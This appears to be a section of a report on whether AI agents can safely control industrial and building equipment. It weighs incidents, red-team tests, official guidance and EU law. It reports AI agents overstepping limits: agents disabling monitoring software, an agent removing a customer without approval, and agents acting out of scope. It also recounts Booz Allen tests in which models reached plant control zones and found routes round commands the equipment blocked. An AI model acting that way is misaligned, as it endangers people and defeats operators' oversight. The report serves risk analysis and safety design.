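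### A building locked out of its own controls

In 2021, a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors, shutter controllers and other devices in an office building it had equipped. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that attackers had erased the functions of three-quarters of the building's devices and locked them with a password. For several weeks, staff had to turn the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers.

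The firm asked the manufacturers for help, but they could not unlock the devices either. The password was a security feature meant to prevent unwanted changes, but it now prevented repairs. CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023), named after the technology the devices used, warns that users often cannot reset this password without entering the current one.

The firm sent several devices to Limes Security, a company that specialises in industrial systems. Its researchers found the password in the memory of one device, and it worked on all of them. Once the engineers had the password, they reprogrammed the devices and had the building running again within 30 minutes. This was lucky, because the attackers could have used a different password for each device. Eberstaller, one of the researchers, notes in the presentation *House of Br1cks* that most similar devices they had seen do have some kind of factory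 reset.

By November 2022, attackers had hit at least 20 buildings, according to *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022). One German building's system kept no logs, so researchers could not trace the source of the attack.

In Google's data centres, local controls can take over if the AI fails, but in the German building the local controls themselves failed, leaving only the circuit breakers. An agent could cause a similar lockout without an attacker being involved. If asked to secure a building's devices, it might set a password on each one and end its session without saving the passwords where staff could find them. The manufacturers' association, KNX, recommends setting the password during installation and giving it to the building's owner with the project documents.

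### Comfort and safety on the same network

Ordinary heating and lighting are good candidates for an agent that acts first and reports afterwards, because a slightly overheated office causes only some discomfort and wasted energy. Losing heat in freezing weather can be much more serious, as it was in Lviv.

Smoke control has much less room for error. During a fire, fans and dampers (movable plates inside air ducts) keep smoke out of the stairs that people use to escape. A fan that starts ten minutes late may not help them. An agent might also shut a damper for a good reason, such as saving heat, months before a fire, and no one would notice the problem until then unless they tested the system.

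Door locks are difficult to make safe because the right position depends on the danger. Unlocking an exit helps people leave during a fire, but unlocking a hospital pharmacy lets anyone reach the drugs. Many exits therefore have a mechanical bar that opens the door from the inside even if the electronic lock is engaged. Dark Reading mentions a 2016 ransomware attack that affected room locks at an Austrian hotel.

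In hospitals, a small change in fan speed can reverse the airflow between a room and the corridor. A room for a patient with an airborne infection normally draws in air from the corridor so that contaminated air does not leak out. Suppose a supply fan brings in 500 cubic metres of air an hour and an exhaust fan removes 600. The remaining 100 cubic metres flow in from the corridor. If an agent slows the exhaust fan by 20 per cent to save energy, the fan removes only 480 cubic metres an hour, and 20 cubic metres an hour flow out into the corridor.

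If an agent cut fan speed by 20 per cent in an infectious patient's hospital room, the temperature might hardly change, so an agent monitoring only temperature and energy use would record a success. A pressure sensor could reveal that air was escaping into the corridor, though perhaps only after someone there had caught the infection. The same reduction in an office might make the air a little stuffy, so permission to change fan speeds throughout a hospital would cover both harmless and dangerous actions.

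## How far industrial incidents are evidence about AI agents

AI agents had no known part in the industrial accidents and attacks described so far. Applying those incidents to agents takes an argument with three premises:

1. The safeguard failed because of the process or the equipment's interface, and not because of who gave the command.
2. An agent would send its commands through the same interface.
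3. The agent's own safeguards would not have supplied whatever was missing.

If all three are true of an incident, the safeguard would also fail for an agent in the same situation. For several incidents, at least one is doubtful.

### Whether the sender matters

A simple check is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the same command had come from someone else. At Oldsmar it would not have, because the water would have taken just as long to reach the town whether an intruder or an employee had entered the wrong dose. The buildings in Lviv would have cooled just as fast after an honest mistake. Any person or program reading the level gauge at Texas City would have received the same false reading. At Hatch, according to Krebs, rebooting the updated computer would have reset the control system's data no matter who had installed the update.

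A command can also do damage that nobody intended. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations. An agent that was only trying to identify the devices on a network might cause the same disruption.

Who sent the commands mattered more in Ukraine in 2015, where the attackers deliberately corrupted the converters and locked the operators out of their computers. Someone who had opened the same breakers by mistake could probably have closed them from the control room within minutes. The outage, which lasted up to six hours, is therefore a poor guide to how long one caused by an agent's mistake would last.

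### Whether an agent would use the same interface

The best recent evidence on this comes from the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested how far AI models could get inside an industrial network. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a factory. The laboratory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, supervisory software, a motor drive and a robot arm. Staff told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no engineering documents.

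*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios and moved equipment within minutes. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, less than the 20 minutes that exida's rule of thumb allows an operator to respond. The models had to wait for a person's consent before causing any physical effect.

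The models' methods matter more here than their perfect score. Pogorelec reports that they mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. The equipment also blocked some commands regardless of who sent them, though the models often found another way. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in another run, a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely.

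These tests are evidence of what the models could reach and how quickly, but not of how often an agent would cause an accident. Booz Allen instructed the models to attack, whereas an agent with a maintenance job has no reason to take over a robot arm. The company also sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from alarming results.

An agent may gain access to plant equipment without anyone deciding that it should. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* acknowledges that most plants have not formally deployed agents in their operational technology (OT), but warns that AI may already be running on devices with authorised access to it. If an engineer installs an assistant on a laptop that can change a controller's settings, the assistant may be able to change them too.

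A plant can also give an agent a narrower interface than its staff have. Joo and Kim's agents could change setpoints only through software that enforced fixed limits. If Oldsmar had connected an agent through similar software with a limit of, for example, 1,000 parts per million, the software would have rejected 11,100. The premise would then be false, and the incident would be evidence only about plants without such a limit. If the same limit had applied to staff, it would also have stopped an employee from entering 11,100 by mistake.

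People can reach equipment in ways that a software agent cannot. Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The investigator at Maroochy went to pumping station 14 and saw that nobody had tampered with it. An agent would have to ask a person to do either, so recovery could be slower than in the published incidents if the agent were working alone at night.

### Whether the agent's own safeguards would have helped

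The argument is weakest for incidents in which people lacked information about the command. At Oldsmar, a preview showing the dose setting changing from 100 to 11,100 would have given someone a good chance of stopping the command before it reached the controller. At Maroochy, engineers spent weeks working out that a person was sending the false messages. They would have had much less to work out if the sender had been an agent that kept a complete log of its commands under its own identity.

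At Texas City, a preview could have helped only if it had compared the flows into and out of the tower instead of relying on the level gauge.

In Lviv, rollback could have restored the controllers' settings and an audit trail could have shown which had changed, but neither would have warmed the buildings. An approval gate would probably not have helped at Hatch, because the engineer did not know that the update would affect the control system. The gate might have worked if the request had gone to one of the technicians who knew the networks were connected.

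These differences arise because the software safeguards display, delay, record or reverse commands. They can therefore make up for missing information about a command, but they seldom provide a correct measurement, reveal an undocumented connection, or heat a cold building.

Suppose an agent deletes a company's production database and its backups. The company cannot restore the data because the same account could delete both. The failure has little to do with AI, since a person using that account could have done the same damage. The company can prevent a repeat by keeping another copy where the agent has no access. A plant can protect its controller programs the same way, as the heat and power plant in Poland did, but a backup cannot undo a loss of heating that has already happened.

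### What attacks and published cases leave out

Most well-documented incidents are attacks or human errors, and attacks tend to make recovery look harder than it would be after a mistake. An attacker may choose the most damaging command, hide its effects and disable the equipment people would use to reverse it. An agent that raised the wrong setpoint would be unlikely to do all of this by accident.

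The distinction between attacks and accidents is less clear for AI agents than for people. OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring software while carrying out routine instructions, and an agent asked to secure a building could lock the owners out by losing a password. An agent can therefore do some of what an attacker would do without an attacker's aim. The attack cases remain relevant to this kind of behaviour, even if they are a poor model of ordinary mistakes.

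Published cases are also few and unrepresentative. Oldsmar became famous because officials announced an intrusion. If the operator had immediately realised that it was a typing error, probably nobody outside the plant would have heard of it. News coverage still favours attacks over mistakes such as an operator entering the wrong pressure and correcting it ten minutes later. Pogorelec, for example, reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states in the six months to October 2026, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days.

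This selection makes the incidents almost useless for estimating how often safeguards fail. They are better evidence of how safeguards fail. Investigators needed only one tower to establish that a gauge can show a falling level while the liquid rises. An engineer cannot estimate from that one case how many other gauges have the same fault, or how often somebody notices it in time.

### How agents differ from plant staff

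Agents have some advantages over people. An agent could have compared the flows at Texas City every minute. The IEEE Computer Society makes a similar case for connecting data from across a factory. Small variations early in production may predict a defect much later, but they become visible only when software examines the records of both stages together.

An agent also doesn't get tired. Anthropic's testers became worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session went on, and an automated check has no comparable reason to get worse. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of the security company Frenos, was talking about attackers when he told Sabin that AI is patient and doesn't need to eat or sleep. In a plant, the same persistence helps when an agent is watching a gauge but does harm when it keeps trying to get around a limit.

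Speed is a disadvantage when the agent is wrong. An agent that made one change per call, at three seconds a call (roughly the speed in Vyas and colleagues' tests), could make 400 changes in 20 minutes. A person who misunderstood the plant in the same way would make far fewer changes before a colleague noticed.

Copies of the same agent can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a company has 100 buildings, each with its own operator, and each operator has a 1 in 100 chance every year of making an error that turns off the heating. On average, one building a year loses its heat. Now suppose the company replaces the operators with 100 copies of an agent that turns off the heating when it receives a certain unusual temperature reading. Each year, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a cold night produces that reading in every building. The average is still one building a year, but now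 all 100 lose their heat on the same night, about once in 100 years. Restarting them all at the rate Lviv's staff restarted heating points, about 23 an hour, would take more than four hours.

Older incidents involving one operator at one plant are a poor guide to failures that affect many sites at once. The Lviv heating outage and the Ukrainian power cuts are closer because many sites failed at about the same time, although attackers caused those failures.

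The models also differ widely. Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems, without letting them carry out the plans. Sabin reports that in 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded 18 to 32 per cent of the time. Planning an attack is a different skill from running a plant safely, so these figures don't measure how likely a model is to cause an accident. But with gaps this large, evidence about one model may not apply to another, including an updated version of the agent a plant already uses.

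The difference in suspicion between people and agents is also less clear than Computer Weekly's *Rogue agents* suggests. It argues that a person who unexpectedly gains access to sensitive data will probably sense that something is wrong and report it, whereas an agent treats any access as given. But in one of Booz Allen's tests, a model recognised without help that a device was critical to safety, and still went on to work out how it might take control of the device, in keeping with its instructions. People do not always report what looks odd either. At Oldsmar, the operator did not at first report the moving cursor.

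Some risks that sound specific to AI have older equivalents. CISA and its partner agencies warn that models of a process can drift and that AI can lead to bypassed safety processes. Plants had out-of-date calibration data and bypassed safety functions long before AI agents, so the old incidents are better evidence about agents in these two respects than they first appear.

### Agents as control automation

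AI agents may resemble automatic controllers more than they resemble intruders or careless employees. Hochstein (2026) makes this argument about online services in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. When a service breaks, an on-call engineer investigates and repairs it. Boris Tane, who has founded a company to automate this work, proposes that AI agents respond first and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Hochstein replies that operations work consists of taking actions to keep a system healthy, so an agent that does it is a form of control automation.

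His argument relies on Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems. The more states a controller has to handle, the more complex it needs to be. An AI agent is extremely complex, so it might cope with many different faults. But a complex controller is harder for people to understand, which matters most when something happens that the controller cannot handle.

Hochstein points to two aviation examples. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after the speed readings became unreliable, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, software acting on a false sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

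He expects something similar with agents. They will repair most faults, so companies will let them act without asking. Then the agents will try to fix a complicated fault and make it worse. People will join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

Suppose a tank's level gauge is stuck at a low reading. An agent opens the inlet to fill the tank, sees no change in the reading and opens it further. Each correction is reasonable given the reading but brings the tank closer to overflowing. An operator who arrives at this point has until the tank overflows to discover the faulty gauge, find out how far the agent has opened the inlet and stop the agent from opening it again.

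Tane replies that the agent would call a person before that point. That depends on how engineers build the agent and whether it can recognise that it is failing. Vyas and Mercangöz included such a handover in their design but did not use it in their tests. An agent that trusted the stuck gauge might not count its attempts as failures, because it would take the low readings to mean only that the tank needed more liquid.

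Hochstein's scenario is a prediction about a software incident. The aviation accidents support it, but they involved conventional flight software, which follows rules that engineers can inspect in advance. He thinks agents will become harder to predict as they improve, and cites the security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would have. If he is right, the record of older automation may understate how hard it is to take over from an agent.

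### The missing incident

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published case of an AI agent injuring someone, damaging a plant or stopping production through its own error, although I did only a brief news search and a longer one might find a case. The trade press has raised the worry in articles such as *Are Rogue AI Agents Pushing the Buttons on Your Shop Floor?* (Wilk, Scimeca and colleagues, 2026).

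The nearest documented cases are small. GPT-5's design errors at Ginkgo ruined two plates of laboratory mixtures but hurt nobody. Hofmann and colleagues' models sent a controller the wrong motor speeds during a test. In May 2026, the security company Dragos reported an intrusion caused by an attacker rather than an agent's error. According to Pogorelec, the attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of Mexican government organisations and identify a possible route to water equipment. There was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

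Many companies have seen AI agents misbehave in ordinary business software. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. The figure is a share of companies, so it does not measure how often any one agent acts out of scope, and acting out of scope could mean anything from reading the wrong file to deleting a database. The survey was also not about factory equipment.

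The simplest explanation for the lack of industrial cases is that few agents control equipment that could cause one. In Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), 62 per cent of manufacturers said they were focusing AI on operations, but 48 per cent were still only piloting AI, compared with 34 per cent across all industries. These figures cover AI in general, and agents that directly control equipment are presumably much rarer.

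Some incidents may also have gone unreported or unrecognised. Only 7 per cent of the manufacturers had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. Engineers blamed the equipment for the first Triton shutdown, and they might also blame an agent's mistake on the equipment, or on an operator who shares the agent's login.

A short calculation shows how little the absence of cases proves. If agents have controlled plants for a combined *N* years, and the public hears about a share *r* of the accidents they cause, then with no known accidents the highest plausible rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about:

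3 / (*N* × *r*) accidents per plant per year

Suppose *N* is 100 years and every accident becomes public. The true rate could still be 0.03 a year, or one accident per plant every 33 years. If only one accident in ten becomes public, the rate could be 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. The surveys of industrial AI give neither *N* nor *r*, so the clean record is compatible both with very safe agents and with agents too dangerous to connect to a valve.

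## How much control guidance and industry would give an agent

There is too little accident data to determine how much control an agent should have over physical equipment, so regulators and plant operators have to decide on other grounds. Security agencies mostly want a person between the AI and the equipment, but some plants already let AI move valves for weeks without anyone approving each change.

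### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, take the most detailed cautious position. They write in their December 2025 guidance that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). One reason is that a model can produce a plausible but false answer, which operators may act on. Another is that AI can link actions more closely, so that one failure sets off others.

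The agencies are less strict about ordinary control. They ask operators to "limit" active control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, but they don't prohibit it. Where an AI system changes control logic, they suggest that a person step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. This seems to allow the system to act alone between those points.

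They also prefer that a plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant. With this setup, an agent could recommend a new setpoint, but an operator would have to enter it. A strictly one-way link would also have prevented the data reset that Krebs described at the Hatch nuclear plant.

If the AI fails, the agencies want the process to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance what triggers the switch, such as output that falls below a performance threshold. The fallback works only if staff still have the skills to run the process, and the agencies warn that relying on AI may erode those skills.

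The agencies advise operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises this advice as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. The companies that contributed to the guidance include BP, which owned the Texas City refinery at the time of the 2005 explosion.

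### Official guidance since then

In May 2026, six of the nine agencies issued further guidance in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers agents built on language models, mainly in ordinary IT, and refers readers to the December document for governance in OT. It is stricter than that document in telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies assume agents will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

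Guidance and industry sources recommend sorting an agent's actions by likelihood of harm, impact and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact ones. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Magentic-UI follows this only in part, because a second language model decides whether actions marked "maybe" need approval.

The agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person by default. That is sensible for a payment, but in an industrial plant the default response would also have to include putting the process in a safe state.

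In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to carry out a user's request, without the user's explicit approval. The agent could not reverse the change. The agency again advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Two months later, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

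NIST is also preparing more encouraging guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a planned profile, or set of risk-management practices, that would give operators of critical infrastructure more confidence to deploy AI agents. Its examples include AI that optimises a system, degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. But it also lists deterministic behaviour, where the same inputs always produce the same output, among the sector's needs. Language models usually don't work this way, so an agent might need a layer of fixed rules between it and the equipment to come close to meeting that need.

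### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-known case for letting AI control equipment directly began at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it in a distillation column from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Changes in the weather disrupted this balance, and neither PID control nor more advanced conventional control could maintain it, so operators adjusted the valves themselves.

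Software from the automation company Yokogawa controlled the valves continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while people did little more than monitor it. The software used reinforcement learning, as did the intrusion-response agent described earlier, and did not use a language model. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the products made during this period met the plant's standards and went to customers.

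The companies gave the software control in steps over 18 months. It first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. The team then checked its decisions against past records and live readings, and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with them. During this test stage, operators approved the software's proposed valve settings and entered them by hand. Once the software had passed, the plant dropped the approval step and let it control the valves itself, with the existing interlocks still in place and a plan for malfunctions.

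The software continued to run the column after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant formally adopted it in March 2023. By then it had worked for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems and 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control.

Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that the software keeps the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level, and that they hope to reduce that to 2 per cent. They were not worried about giving it control, because the plant has separate safety instruments and they could switch the software off. During the 35 days, though, operators phoned several times to ask whether they should switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. If the operators had been approving each move, they might well have refused some that worked.

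Switching the software off would presumably mean adjusting the valves by hand again, since ordinary automation had never managed this job.

Yokogawa's two accounts differ on how well the software handles changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. Unless the accounts refer to different shutdowns, the evidence that the original model could handle a modified plant is weaker than the announcement suggests.

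The run is good evidence that AI can do this particular job, but it can't show that accidents are rare. By the formula in the previous section, one accident-free year at one plant is compatible with a true rate of up to three accidents a year. The run is also weak evidence about language-model agents. The software at Yokkaichi only had to choose positions for two valves, while a language-model agent may have dozens of tools and can look for another route when software blocks a command.

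### A gas plant and commercial buildings

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several agents of the same type were controlling a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and kept the plant's safety functions. It extended the agents' control in three phases.

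Early results showed that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent, electricity use fell by about 5 per cent, and operators intervened much less. Aramco was still evaluating the system in detail.

Companies that work with language models sounded more cautious in 2026. Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said at a conference on 1 October that the company's industrial customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while frontier models "could be at 85%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*).

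An agent that makes one decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. At 85 per cent accuracy, it would make about 43 wrong decisions a day, compared with about one every nine and a half years at 99.9999 per cent.

The comparison is rough, because accuracy depends on the task and Venkatarayalu was not reporting a test. Wrong decisions also do more harm in some systems than in others. If fixed limits keep an office between 19 and 23 °C, 43 poor choices a day would waste energy and annoy people. For a safety function, 85 per cent accuracy would be unacceptable. If the model failed in 15 per cent of emergencies, it would not meet even the weakest safety integrity level, which allows failure in at most 10 per cent.

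Venkatarayalu expects "a semi-autonomous world" in which operators gradually come to trust the systems. AJ Wijesinghe, chief AI officer at the water-management company Ecolab, said that agent technology was not yet mature enough to run at scale on its own. Cost was also an obstacle, because using the best available model for high-volume work was sometimes more expensive for Ecolab than employing people. The company later cut the cost by 70 to 80 per cent.

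Possible energy savings still give customers a reason to want more automation. Some that have already saved 7 per cent of their energy with existing controls ask Honeywell whether AI could save another 30 or 40 per cent.

### What EU law will require

Two EU laws will turn parts of this debate into binding duties, but the main ones do not yet apply.

The 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers products such as robot arms and packaging machines, but not a whole chemical process. A control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must not make a machine act beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions by such systems, and an outside assessment of safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. It is less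 clear whether a language model that stops learning before installation counts as self-evolving.

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent with a safety role at a waterworks like Oldsmar's or a heating network like Lviv's could therefore fall under the Act. Chemical plants such as Yokkaichi's are not on that list, though the Act may cover AI inside some of their equipment through product-safety law.

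The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

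The National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause in AI regulation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation. Machine builders therefore need to check the current text of both laws.

The AI Act's article on human oversight requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state.

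The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. An operator who watches an agent and can switch it off might be enough, if the operator understands what the agent is doing. But the article refers to a safe state for the AI system, so a plant that follows it still has to work out a safe state for the process.

It is harder to decide whether an agent that only saves energy counts as a safety component. The Act's original definition includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe an agent that adjusts chlorine doses to save money. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

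### Routine optimisation and independent protection

The main disagreement is about routine optimisation, the small adjustments that keep a process efficient within its normal range. Nobody in these examples proposes letting a language model decide when to shut down a reactor. The agencies would mostly keep a person involved in active control, whereas Yokogawa's customers have people monitor the process rather than make individual decisions.

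Having an operator approve each adjustment is hardly practical. If software adjusted two valves once a minute, the operator would receive 2,880 approval requests a day. That is 20 times the target in the alarm standards, which is about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. A plant with such a process must either let the software act alone within limits or give up most of the software's benefit.

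The Yokkaichi column would meet some of the agencies' criteria. Established technology had failed, the team tested the software in stages, and operators could return to manual control. The agencies are also concerned that a problem may escalate before anyone notices. That concern is easier to address in a column whose liquid level staff already monitor than in a process where the danger isn't measured directly.

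The case for caution is stronger for a language-model agent with broad access. Fixed limits on each setting don't prevent the combinations of small changes that Koelemij warns about, and they don't constrain an agent that can change them. Joo and Kim's air-handling system suggests a middle course, in which language models choose setpoints and separate software keeps them within allowed ranges. The 14 runs of that system are far less evidence than the year of operation at Yokkaichi.

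The agencies and industry both want protection that keeps working when the AI is wrong. The agencies ask for failsafes, Yokkaichi's staff relied on separate safety instruments, and Google checks the AI's settings again locally at its data centres.

Honeywell's plans for buildings could test this agreement. The company would first connect a building's heating, fire control and door access, and AI agents would then learn how these systems relate and run them. The fire system can still protect people from the agents' mistakes if the agents can only read it, but if they can also change its settings, one mistake could both cause a danger and disable the protection against it.
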